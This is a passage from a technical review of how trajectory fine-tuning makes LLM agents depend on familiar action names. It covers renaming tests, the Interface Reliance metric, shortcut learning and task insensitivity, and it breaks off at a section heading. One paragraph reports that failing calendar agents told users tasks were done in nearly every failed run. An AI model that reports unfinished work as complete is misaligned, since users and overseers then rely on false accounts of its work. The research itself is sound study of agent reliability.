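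Larger models sometimes repeat failed calls too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash made at least one identical repeat call in 30 to 45 per cent of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it chose one step at a time, often after an error or an empty result. *SciAgentGym* (2026) analyses 6,617 errors by agents that use scientific tools and finds that weaker models tended to get stuck repeating calls, while stronger models also made mistakes but recovered. Fine-tuning on scientific trajectories reduced redundant calls, so imitation does not make agents more repetitive in general.

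*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes that this kind of imitation occurs because the model attends too strongly to the corresponding positions in its own earlier replies. If so, habit and copying probably both contribute to the repeated calls in the renamed environments. Before training, the Gemma and Qwen3 models almost never wrote `go to` after the renaming, so they rarely had a failed call to copy. After training, they make the first failed call out of habit, and its presence in the record may then help cause the repeats.

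### Old usage remembered from an earlier task

An agent can also pick up an outdated name within a single conversation. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on simple calendar, task-list and mail services. In one test, the agent schedules an event and correctly lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests` without announcing the change, and the user asks for a second event. The tool definition shown to the agent now lists `guests`.

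The agents completed 49 per cent of these second tasks, compared with 99 per cent for agents that had not done the first task and 100 per cent for agents whose experience was still valid. Xu and colleagues also found a 49 per cent completion rate when they pooled the renamed field with two other visible changes, one to the structure of the request and one to the permitted values. In 69 per cent of those runs, the agent's first attempt followed the old usage.

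The agents seem mostly to have copied their own earlier calls. In 135 of 144 first tasks with a renamed field or a changed structure, the agent had not looked at the documentation, so the conversation contained no old documentation for it to follow. It still used the old field in 61 per cent of the second tasks. More experience made the problem worse, with success across five kinds of change falling from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 26 per cent after ten.

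In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that the definition no longer included `duration_minutes` but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." This is the clearest available example of an agent using the old interface after reading the new one.

The shop in PIPE rejects every outdated call and supplies the new name, but in these failures the calendar accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores an event without participants. The agent gets the same reply as for a correct request, so it has no reason to try again. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, it told the user that the task was done.

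In the calendar and task-list tests, agents that checked what they had stored usually corrected it. Among runs that began with the old usage, 94 of 97 succeeded when the agent read back the result, compared with 1 of 184 when it did not. Whether the agent checked also explains most of the variation between models, whose success rates ranged from 5 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 100 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen3.8-Flash also usually wrote the old usage first, but it checked every time.

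The figure of 94 out of 97 may be too favourable, because those agents had chosen to check. Xu and colleagues also tried a service that returned the stored object after every request. Success rose from 45 to 79 per cent, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and did not correct it.

In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) found similar persistence when old names stay valid but change meaning. Their agents work with 28 tools with random identifiers such as `fn_3d8a`, and must discover what each one does by trial. Between tasks, seven identifiers swap functions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B then made 3.67 outdated calls per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93.

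Some of these calls are reasonable. The agent is not told that the identifiers have changed, and on average one of the four tools each task needs has been renamed. Even an ideal agent would make about one outdated call per task before it could notice. Claude Sonnet 5 made more than that but still completed every task in this condition.

The four experiments place the old name in different parts of the system and respond to it differently:

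| Experiment | Where the old name comes from | What happens when the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The model's weights, after fine-tuning | An error message gives the new name |
| Gumaan | A failed call in the record | An error message describes the problem |
| Xu and colleagues | A successful call in the record | The service accepts the call but ignores or misapplies the outdated part |
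| Toh and colleagues | A successful call in the record | A different function runs |

Habits from the conversation may be easier to correct than habits from training. Most of the agents that Xu and colleagues tested fixed their mistake once they looked at the result. The trained Gemma 3 4B made more than 13 calls to deprecated names per ScienceWorld task, even though each error message gave the replacement. But the models in the two studies also differ in age and probably in size, which could explain the contrast. Xu and colleagues did not test a service that rejects unknown fields. Testing their six models on such a service would show whether an explicit error is enough to end a habit that comes only from the conversation.

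## Choosing between an old and a new name when both work

If an agent's score falls when a shop stops accepting `click`, that doesn't show whether the agent would choose `click` over `press` if both worked. GPT-5-mini's results in the AgentGym shop showed that a score can fall sharply even if the agent hardly ever calls the old names. An agent could also strongly prefer `click` but switch to `press` as soon as it had to. Its score would hardly fall, so a renaming test would miss the preference.

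### The two-name test

Gu and colleagues tested which names agents prefer by offering two for every action. The prompt lists the original name and a synonym, and the environment accepts either one in any call. In the knowledge-graph task, for example, `get_relations` and `list_relations` run the same function. The agent's calls show which name it favours.

Language models often favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, so each agent goes through all the tasks twice, once with `get_relations` as the function's name and `list_relations` as its alias, and once with the two reversed. The test leaves out symbols such as `z1`, and also Mind2Web, whose prompt has no explicit list of actions.

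Gu and colleagues summarise the calls as *Interface Reliance* (IR):

$$\mathrm{IR} = \left(\rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \dots \times \rho_K\right)^{1/K} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \rho_k = \frac{o_k+\alpha}{s_k+\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $o_k$ is the number of calls to original names in task $k$, $s_k$ is the number of calls to synonyms, and $\rho_k$ is the ratio for that task. The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero when an agent never uses one of the names. IR is the geometric mean of these ratios. A value of 1 means no preference on average, a higher value means a preference for the original names, and a lower value means a preference for the synonyms.

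Gu and colleagues explain their choice of a geometric mean with an example from BabyAI, an environment in which the agent follows instructions on a grid. In some tasks GPT-3.5 made a single call, to a synonym. In others it made 20 calls, all to original names. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratios for one task of each kind are

$$\frac{0+1}{1+1} = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20+1}{0+1} = 21$$

The arithmetic mean is 10.75, almost all of it due to the longer task. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$, reduces the influence of the longer task but doesn't remove it. IR is well above 1 even though the agent chose each name in one of the two tasks.

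### Averaging over the two listing orders

Gu and colleagues describe two ways to combine the runs. According to the main text, they average each task's counts across the two orders and then calculate the ratio. According to the appendix, they calculate the mean logarithm for each order and then average the two means.

These methods can disagree even about the direction of a preference. Suppose that in one task an agent makes 12 original calls and 4 synonym calls when the original names come first, and 0 and 4 when the synonyms come first. The average counts are 6 and 4, so the first method gives

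$$\frac{6+1}{4+1} = 1.4$$

The separate ratios are 13/5 and 1/5, so the second method gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{13}{5} \times \frac{1}{5}} \approx 0.72$$

The same calls look like a mild preference for the original names under one method and for the synonyms under the other. The two methods are most likely to conflict when the agent's runs are much longer under one order, perhaps because it gets stuck.

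### Labels and actions in AgentBench

The table shows IR with $\alpha = 1$ for two untrained agents and two AgentLM models.

| Environment | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3 14B | AgentLM-13B | AgentLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.96 | 1.23 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| Database | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Operating system | 2.72 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 3.90 |
| WebShop | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

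The two highest values come from ALFWorld, where only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` have alternatives. They show a preference for a familiar format but provide no evidence about household commands such as `go to`.

AgentLM-13B seems to have used the old labels almost exclusively, although its IR of 15.50 could be misread as meaning that it used them about 15 times as often as the new ones. If an agent makes $n$ calls in a task and all of them use old labels, its IR is $(n+\alpha)/\alpha$, so the highest possible value depends on the length of the run and the choice of $\alpha$. AgentLM-13B's IR is 29.81 with $\alpha = 0.5$, 15.50 with $\alpha = 1$ and 8.34 with $\alpha = 2$. These are close to the values of 30.0, 15.5 and 8.3 that an agent would have if it used old labels about 14.5 times per task and never used the new ones.

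The same limit makes IR values hard to compare across environments. With $\alpha = 1$, IR can't exceed 6 in a five-step purchase, however strong the agent's preference, but it can reach 21 in a 20-step science experiment.

Some untrained agents also have clear preferences. GPT-3.5's value of 2.72 in the operating-system task may reflect the word `bash`, the usual name of the Linux command shell, which the test pairs with the less common `exec`. In the database task, both untrained agents preferred `Execute` and `Reply` to the original `Operation` and `Answer`. In WebShop, Qwen3 14B preferred `query` and `select`. So 1 is not always the right baseline for a trained agent, and this test did not include the Llama 2 chat models from which AgentLM started.

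### Before and after training in AgentGym

For AgentGym, the four models' values before trajectory fine-tuning provide a proper baseline.

| Environment | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.53 → 2.65 | 0.79 → 3.94 |
| ALFWorld | 0.99 → 4.37 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 1.02 → 1.13 |
| BabyAI | 1.05 → 1.55 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 0.98 → 1.11 |
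| Maze | 0.96 → 1.22 | 0.96 → 1.15 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Weather | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 1.69 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.93 |
| Wordle | 1.03 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

Before training, most IR values are close to 1. In ScienceWorld, however, all four models favoured the synonyms before training and the original names afterwards. Gemma 3 4B ended with the highest IR, but Gemma 3 12B's IR grew by the largest factor, about 19, compared with about 9 for Gemma 3 4B and 5 for each Qwen3 model.

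In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen3 8B on text full of references to one of five equivalent language-detection tools. This raised the model's use of that tool from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent, still below the 20 per cent expected from an even choice. A test of the trained model alone would have suggested a bias against the tool and missed the effect of the added text.

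In AgentGym's ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and BabyAI, ranking the four trained models by IR gives the same order as ranking them by how often they called old names after synonym renaming. This is good evidence that IR reflects the same habit. IR tracks score losses less closely. In ALFWorld, for example, the trained Qwen3 14B has an IR of only 1.13 but lost 11 points with synonyms.

Gu and colleagues say they chose these six environments because agents often called invalid names there. That reason doesn't fit Maze and Wordle, where no model called a deprecated name. They left out the AgentGym version of WebShop, where the trained Gemma 3 4B made about four such calls per task. A comparison of IR and score losses in a web shop therefore has to rely on AgentLM.

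### Following the order of the list

An agent that always picks the first-listed name uses only original names in one run and only synonyms in the other, where the order is reversed. If the runs are equally long, its IR is exactly 1. Reversing the order keeps this habit from being mistaken for a preference for either name, but it also means that the habit can't be detected from the final IR.

Other published figures suggest that this happened in ALFWorld. Gu and colleagues also report arithmetic means of the task ratios, to show how unstable they are. For the untrained Gemma 3 12B, these are 17.96, 9.25 and 4.92 with $\alpha$ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. An agent that made 17.5 calls per run, using only original names in half the runs and only synonyms in the other half, would have nearly the same means (18.0, 9.3 and 4.9). Its IR would be 1, and Gemma's is 0.99.

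This close match suggests that Gemma used one kind of name throughout each run, although we can't tell from the figures whether the listing order decided which. The figures also suggest that the calculation followed the appendix, since averaging the counts first would have given a ratio of 1 for every task if only the order mattered. The table of arithmetic means has a separate error. Some means for trained agents are lower than the corresponding IR, which is impossible if both use the same ratios, so the table probably divides synonyms by originals. The direction of division makes no difference for an even split.

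Current models often pick the first tool listed when the tools differ only in name. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models pairs of tools that differed only in the name of the tool or of its server. In a task about placing orders, every model picked the first-listed tool in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. The researchers had balanced which tool came first, so each name received about half the choices.

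The preferred position can differ between models. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models picked the first of two identical listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first in only 21 per cent of trials. The smaller OpenAI model's preference for the first listing disappeared when only one tool covered the region or language the task needed. An agent has no such reason to choose between two names for the same action, because both do what the task needs.

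The choice model that Li and colleagues used shows what IR discards. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the original name, $\beta$ the influence of the name, and $\gamma$ the influence of being listed first. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \begin{cases}\beta + \gamma & \text{if the original name comes first}\\ \beta - \gamma & \text{if the synonym comes first}\end{cases}$$

The average of the two lines is $\beta$, so averaging the logarithms over both orders cancels the effect of position. Half the difference is $\gamma$, which would show how strongly position affects the agent's choice, but Gu and colleagues publish only the average. If an agent always takes the first name, even $\beta$ is unknown, because the agent may have a real preference that is too weak to overcome the effect of position. Li and colleagues mark such cases as uninterpretable instead of treating them as evidence of no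 preference.

### AgentLM's value of 1 in WebShop

IR and the rename gap diverge most in the AgentBench version of WebShop. AgentLM-13B and AgentLM-70B show no preference for `search` and `click` over `query` and `select` when both sets of names work, but both models lose nearly all of their score when only the synonyms work. The table compares AgentLM-70B's IR with its rename gap for the same synonyms.

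| Environment | IR | Rename gap with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 9.91 | −5.0 |
| Operating system | 3.90 | −8.3 |
| Database | 2.20 | −40.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 1.03 | −10.4 |
| WebShop | 0.93 | −47.9 |

The loss was smallest where IR was highest and largest where IR was lowest. The ALFWorld gap is probably one task out of 20, so AgentLM-70B strongly preferred its old labels but could perform nearly as well without them.

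The WebShop value has several possible explanations, and none requires the agent to understand the actions:

- **It followed the list.** Blankenstein and colleagues found a considerable position effect in ToolLLaMA, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to use tools, so this is plausible for AgentLM. But an agent that copies the first name should also write `query` when it is the only name on offer. Its collapse after renaming would then need another cause.
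- **It made no valid calls.** If the longer prompt confused the agent and the shop recognised none of its calls, both counts are zero and every ratio is $\alpha/\alpha = 1$. AgentLM-13B's value is 1.00 for all three choices of $\alpha$, as this explanation predicts. AgentLM-70B's values range from 0.92 to 0.95, so it must have made at least some valid calls.
- **It needed to see the old names.** The words `search` and `click` are always in the two-name prompt. They might trigger the shopping behaviour learned in training even when the agent then writes a synonym. Renaming removes them from the prompt altogether.

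Gu and colleagues give neither the raw counts nor the task scores for the two-name runs, and they counted deprecated-name calls only in AgentGym. The scores for each listing order would help interpret the results. If AgentLM-13B scored about 60 with the original names first and almost nothing with the synonyms first, it probably used whichever name was listed first and could shop only with the old names. If it scored almost nothing in both runs, its IR of 1 would be weak evidence of its preferences.

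### Preference and reliance

There is a similar disagreement in image recognition research. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested image-recognition networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks mostly named the object whose texture they saw. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28 per cent when they disrupted local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, even if they follow texture when the two conflict.

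Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) then pointed out a weakness of the removal test in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, which is that the loss of accuracy depends on how much useful information a change destroys as well as on how much the network relies on that information. When they compared changes that did similar estimated damage, all five networks they tested relied more on texture. The rename gap has the same weakness, so it needs an untrained control.

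Despite its name, Interface Reliance resembles the test with conflicting cues. It measures which name an agent uses more often when both are available, after balancing the effect of listing order. It doesn't measure whether the agent can work without the original name, completes the task, or knows what the action does. A high value is fairly good evidence of a habit, especially if the same model had a value near 1 before training. A value near 1 is much weaker evidence, because indifference, copying from the list and a complete failure to act can all produce it.

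## Whether imitation on one interface teaches names or meanings

According to Gu and colleagues, trajectory fine-tuning can raise a score in two ways. The agent may learn what the actions do, or it may learn an *interface shortcut*, which means choosing an action by its familiar form instead of its described function. The argument that agents take the shortcut has five steps:

1. While the interface stays the same, an agent that reads the action list and an agent that recalls familiar names make the same calls.
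2. The imitation loss and the benchmark score therefore can't tell these two agents apart.
3. When two cues work equally well, training tends to take up the easier one.
4. Renaming the actions without changing the task makes the two agents behave differently.
5. After such a renaming, trained agents lose much of their score and untrained agents don't.

The claim about easier cues is the least secure of these, and the claim about scores holds only in some environments.

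### Two agents that make the same calls

Let $f(c)$ be the function that a situation $c$ calls for, such as opening a product page. Let $\mathcal{I}(f)$ be the name that an interface $\mathcal{I}$ gives to the function $f$, and let $\mathcal{I}_0$ be the interface in the training runs. The two agents then write

$$\text{reading agent: } \mathcal{I}(f(c)) \qquad\qquad \text{recalling agent: } \mathcal{I}_0(f(c))$$

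If the shop still uses $\mathcal{I}_0$, these outputs are identical in every situation, including those that no training run contained, so the agents have the same loss and buy the same deodorant. Recording more runs through the same interface wouldn't separate them, because both would fit the new runs equally well.

A fine-tuned model can choose tools from memory, without a list in its prompt. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained small models to plan industrial maintenance and monitoring with 23 tools. Leaving the tool list out shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. On 30 new scenarios, a fine-tuned Gemma 4 model scored 0.635 out of 1 for choosing the right tools. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.47 with the full list and 0 without it. These models had no list during training,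 so the result doesn't show that an agent with a list would stop using it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. No test with the original layout could have shown which of the two it had learned.

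This problem also occurs in imitation learning. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. Its training loss is low, but it drives badly. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's held-out actions better than a network without them, but had about twice as many collisions.

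The driving network wrongly relies on the brake light, whereas the recalling agent fails to use the action list. GPT-4 wrote `click` in its WebShop runs partly because its prompt listed that name, but the list never varied, so the recordings do not show its influence.

The driving network also starts to fail as soon as it controls the car, because the light no longer comes on before it brakes. Nothing comparable happens in the original shop, so *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robot imitation, gives a closer parallel. In it, a robot learns to find a coffee cup by looking for the bowl that always stands beside it. This works as long as the bowl stays there, just as the `click` habit works as long as the shop keeps the name.

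### Whether recalling is easier than reading

The third step rests on a broad pattern in neural networks, for which Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training method favours simple functions. But they stress that which solutions are easy to learn depends on the combination of the network's design, data, loss and training method, and that strong claims are possible only in simple cases.

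Many of their examples are image classifiers that learned their task from labelled pictures, but a language model can already read an action list before fine-tuning. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models almost never called an old name after a renaming before they were fine-tuned, so the list may well have been the easier cue for them.

Recall could still grow during fine-tuning, because any change that makes `click` more likely lowers the loss. Suppose a model already gives `click` a probability of 0.9 by reading the list. Training can close most of the remaining gap by making `click` more likely in anything that looks like a shop, whatever the list contains. This is never penalised, because the training data contain no shop in which `click` is wrong. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

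The best evidence for something like a preference for easier cues is that agents called deprecated action names more often after training. But the increase was very large in ScienceWorld and close to zero in the weather environment. A preference for easier cues explains little of this difference unless one can predict which cue will be easier in each environment.

### What a renaming can separate

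If the shop changes `click` to `press`, the reading agent writes `press` while the recalling agent writes `click`. De Haan and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for driving, which is to switch the brake light on or off and watch what the expert does, to find out whether the light makes the expert brake. They call this an intervention and prove that, under mild assumptions, correctly predicting the results of interventions requires knowing the true causes. Renaming an action is an intervention on the action list, but it is a clean one only if the new name is no harder to use than the old one.

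However, the test distinguishes between two sources of an action's *name*. Both agents in the formula work out $f(c)$, so both identify that the situation calls for opening a product page. Gu and colleagues write that trained agents "may not truly internalize tool semantics", which claims more than the test shows. The models trained by Shemla and colleagues had learned what each tool was for well enough to plan for new requests, but they would still fail if someone renamed the tools without giving them the new names.

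AgentLM-7B learned more than its worst score suggests. In the shopping environment that Tajdini and colleagues used, its score collapsed when synonyms replaced the action names but hardly fell when neutral identifiers replaced them. An agent that had learned only the strings `search` and `click` would have failed in both cases.

Real agents also take some action names from the prompt and recall others from training. In WebShop, the trained Gemma 3 4B nearly always used `z1` and `z2` when the prompt listed them, but often went back to `click` when the prompt listed `press`. Asking how strongly an agent favors the names it was trained on over the listed ones is therefore more useful than asking whether it learned names or meanings.

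The fifth step holds clearly in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In most of the other AgentGym environments, the trained agents' extra losses are too small or too uncertain to support it.

Part of the training gain survives renaming. In AgentGym's WebShop, agents kept at least 85 per cent of it under new names. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and reasonably take it as a sign that fine-tuning teaches both meanings and shortcuts. The scores therefore support the claim that some of the improvement depends on names, in a proportion that varies with the environment, but not the claim that imitation teaches names instead of meanings.

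### In what sense these agents overfit

Overfitting usually means doing well on the training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. By this definition, the agents mostly don't overfit. AgentLM-13B, for example, did well on shopping instructions outside its training data, as long as the actions kept their names.

Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between overfitting and shortcuts. An overfitted solution fails on new examples from the same source, while a shortcut works on those examples and fails only when the examples differ systematically. The drop in performance after renaming fits the description of a shortcut. Tajdini and colleagues likewise call it a failure to generalise across interfaces rather than a result of fitting noise in the training examples.

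The word does fit in a narrower sense, if the interface counts as something that training samples. Suppose an agent will have to work with interfaces drawn from some range $P$. Its expected score is then

$$\bar{S} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{I} \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,r \mid \mathcal{I}\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the score on one task. AgentTraj-L contains thousands of WebShop runs, so it samples the tasks well, but it contains only one WebShop interface. An agent has overfitted to that interface if training raises its score there by much more than it raises $\bar{S}$. An ordinary benchmark measures only the inner average, for the single interface $\mathcal{I}_0$.

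How overfitted an agent looks therefore depends on which interfaces $P$ contains. AgentLM-7B looks hardly overfitted if $P$ contains only neutral identifiers, but nearly totally overfitted if $P$ contains only synonyms such as `find` and `press`. A statement that an agent "overfits to its interface" needs to specify which other interfaces are being considered.

### Eight epochs of training

Gu and colleagues also tracked reliance on the interface during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on AgentInstruct for eight epochs (passes through the data) and tested it after each one.

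In the database task, where renaming changes only labels, early training raised the score with the original labels and lowered it with new labels. Interface Reliance also rose. With further training, the score with new labels recovered, the gap between the two scores narrowed, and Interface Reliance fell slightly.

The recovery was weaker in the operating-system task and appeared mainly when the new names were symbols rather than synonyms. Gu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is harder to overcome when the new names carry no meaning. This seems backwards, since the symbols are the names without meaning.

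They ran a similar experiment in ScienceWorld, training Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B for eight epochs each on that environment's trajectories. Here the gap lasted throughout training. Both models scored fairly high with the original names and much lower after renaming. Interface Reliance stayed high in Qwen3 and was even higher in Gemma.

The shortcut argument alone does not easily explain the recovery in the database task. Each epoch repeats the same runs with the same labels, so the loss adds no new pressure to read the labels in the prompt. Gu and colleagues suggest that the agent partly shifted back towards learning meanings. Alternatively, the agent may just have got better at the task, for instance at writing SQL, which would help under any labels. The slight fall in Interface Reliance weakly supports the first explanation.

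The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, might also matter. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared across examples, while small ones allow more complex ones. The standard schedule that Gu and colleagues describe lowers the rate as training proceeds. If training here also followed that schedule, the model would have learned the simple habit first.

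Some of the change in scores could also be noise. The standard error of a single score can be about 3 points in the database task and 4 in the operating-system task, and each model was apparently trained only once.

Even so, a developer who chooses the checkpoint with the best ordinary score may choose one that performs poorly with new names. The agents in the main AgentGym experiments trained for only one epoch, so some of them may have been near their most fragile stage. In ScienceWorld, at least, more training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

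### Many actions and few trajectories

Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn stronger shortcuts in environments where they have to learn many actions from limited data, because they resort to memorising the form of successful calls. They call these environments "high-pressure", and their main examples are ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. In a "loose" environment, such as SQLGym, the agent has few actions to learn and many recorded runs, or long ones, to learn them from.

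The table compares this proposal with their AgentGym results. The last column gives the four models' average rename gap after training minus their average gap before it, so a negative number is a loss that training added.

| Environment | Action names | Runs per name | Average rounds per run | Change due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 26 | 82 | 19.9 | −20.4 |
| Weather | 19 | 16 | 5.5 | −3.1 |
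| ALFWorld | 13 | 186 | 13.3 | −19.4 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 101 | 5.7 | −9.0 |
| Maze | 4 | 54 | 4.3 | +5.5 |
| TextCraft | 3 | 125 | 8.0 | −0.8 |
| WebShop | 2 | 1,965 | 5.1 | −6.9 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 1.0 | +4.6 |
| Film | 1 | 215 | 3.9 | −11.9 |
| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 4.2 | −0.5 |

The number of runs per action name is a very poor predictor of the loss added by training. The weather environment has the fewest runs per name and Maze the second fewest, but training added only a small loss in the weather environment and none in Maze. The rank correlation between few runs per name and a large added loss is only about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

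The number of names has a stronger correlation, about 0.5, and the length of the runs has the strongest, about 0.6. The last result fits poorly with the proposal, which counts long runs as an advantage. But with only ten environments, even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance, and the Film result is based on only 20 test tasks.

Other differences could explain the pattern equally well. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld have the longest runs, so an agent has more chances to make mistakes in them. Their action names are mostly everyday verbs, unlike the long technical names of the weather tools. Both are also simulated physical worlds described in text. Because these features vary together, the comparison establishes only a correlation.

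Geirhos and colleagues point out that enlarging a dataset rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts. A thousand more WebShop runs would all use `click`, so the agent would get more practice with the name but still have no reason to read the list. If more runs do help, it must be for a reason other than ruling out the shortcut.

A controlled experiment would keep the environment fixed. A researcher could train copies of the same model on 200, 1,000 and 2,000 ScienceWorld runs, or on tasks that need only five of the 26 commands, and then test each copy with renamed actions. Gu and colleagues compared existing environments instead, so their proposal remains a reasonable guess.

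### Weaker use of instructions in general

Fine-tuning might also make agents follow their prompts less closely in general. The action list would then be one of several instructions that lose influence, and a renaming test would detect a wider problem.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a problem with the task description. They fine-tuned seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on successful runs from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, one environment at a time. During training they measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it writes the next one. They used the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every stage, so changes in what the models wrote could not affect the measurement.

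Attention to the task description declined overall during training, while attention to the current observation increased. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most attention units gave the task description less weight at the end of training than at the start.

Attention is only indirect evidence, because a model can also get information about the task from later tokens that already carry it. Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. In 458 recorded situations, they changed only the task in the prompt, so that the recorded next action became wrong. On a product page where the expert had selected blue, for example, the new task might ask for red. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of all responses that still took the recorded action, before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

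| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The figure rose in every combination of model and environment except Qwen3 4B on WebShop. It also rose in all three environments when Liu, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on them together. A smaller reinforcement learning experiment gave similar results.

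Training the agent to restate the task first did not solve the problem. In one experiment where every training response began this way, the recorded action still became more persistent as training continued. One agent correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

The increases may overstate the loss of sensitivity, because a fine-tuned model is better at producing the expert's actions under any task. A model that rarely takes the recorded action under the original task can't persist in it when the task changes. A fairer measure would divide each figure by how often the same model takes that action under the original task. The improvement at producing expert actions is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Ministral 8B took the wrong action in more than half of the ALFWorld cases after fine-tuning.

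Liu, Lin and colleagues offer an explanation that closely resembles the shortcut argument. A model can predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the customer's request or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. The task description changes from run to run, so ignoring it should increase the model's training error. If the description still loses influence, an action list that never changes could plausibly lose more.

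They then added a penalty to the training loss that applies when the recorded response depends less on the task than it did before fine-tuning. They measured this dependence by how much harder the response is to predict when the task is replaced with a similar one. With the penalty, Qwen3 8B persisted less in the recorded actions, and its average success on held-out kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Using random replacement tasks instead brought little or no gain, perhaps because an unrelated task already makes the recorded response unlikely. The training objective therefore causes at least part of the loss of sensitivity to the task.

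The study supports both the objection and the shortcut argument. An agent that relied less on the prompt would fall back on an old habit more easily, but this doesn't explain where the habit comes from. After training, agents often wrote the exact names from their own trajectories, which a general decline in instruction-following would not explain by itself. AgentLM's failure in the renamed shop also counts against the objection, because most of its training mixture was ordinary conversation, which should have helped preserve its ability to follow instructions.

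Some agents probably fail with renamed actions partly because training damaged their abilities more widely. Training made Qwen3 14B far worse at Maze and Wordle even with the original names, so it had lost more than the ability to adopt new names. Shemla and colleagues also found a trade-off between planning with tools and accuracy on general multiple-choice questions, although such questions test knowledge and reasoning more than how well a model follows a prompt.

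A simple test of the general effect would be to add an unrelated instruction to the prompt, such as ending every thought with a particular word, and compare how often the agent follows it before and after fine-tuning. If compliance fell as sharply as the use of new action names, the objection would be largely right. If the agent kept following the unrelated instruction but still wrote `click`, the problem would lie mainly with the names.

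## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

AgentLM and the agents trained on AgentGym trajectories learned by copying an expert through a single interface. Either the copying or the single interface could explain why they struggle with renamed actions. Agents trained on a single interface without copying an expert help separate the two explanations.

Such agents usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for the result. Training makes calls more likely if they lead to a high reward and less likely if they lead to a low one.

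### What a reward can teach about names

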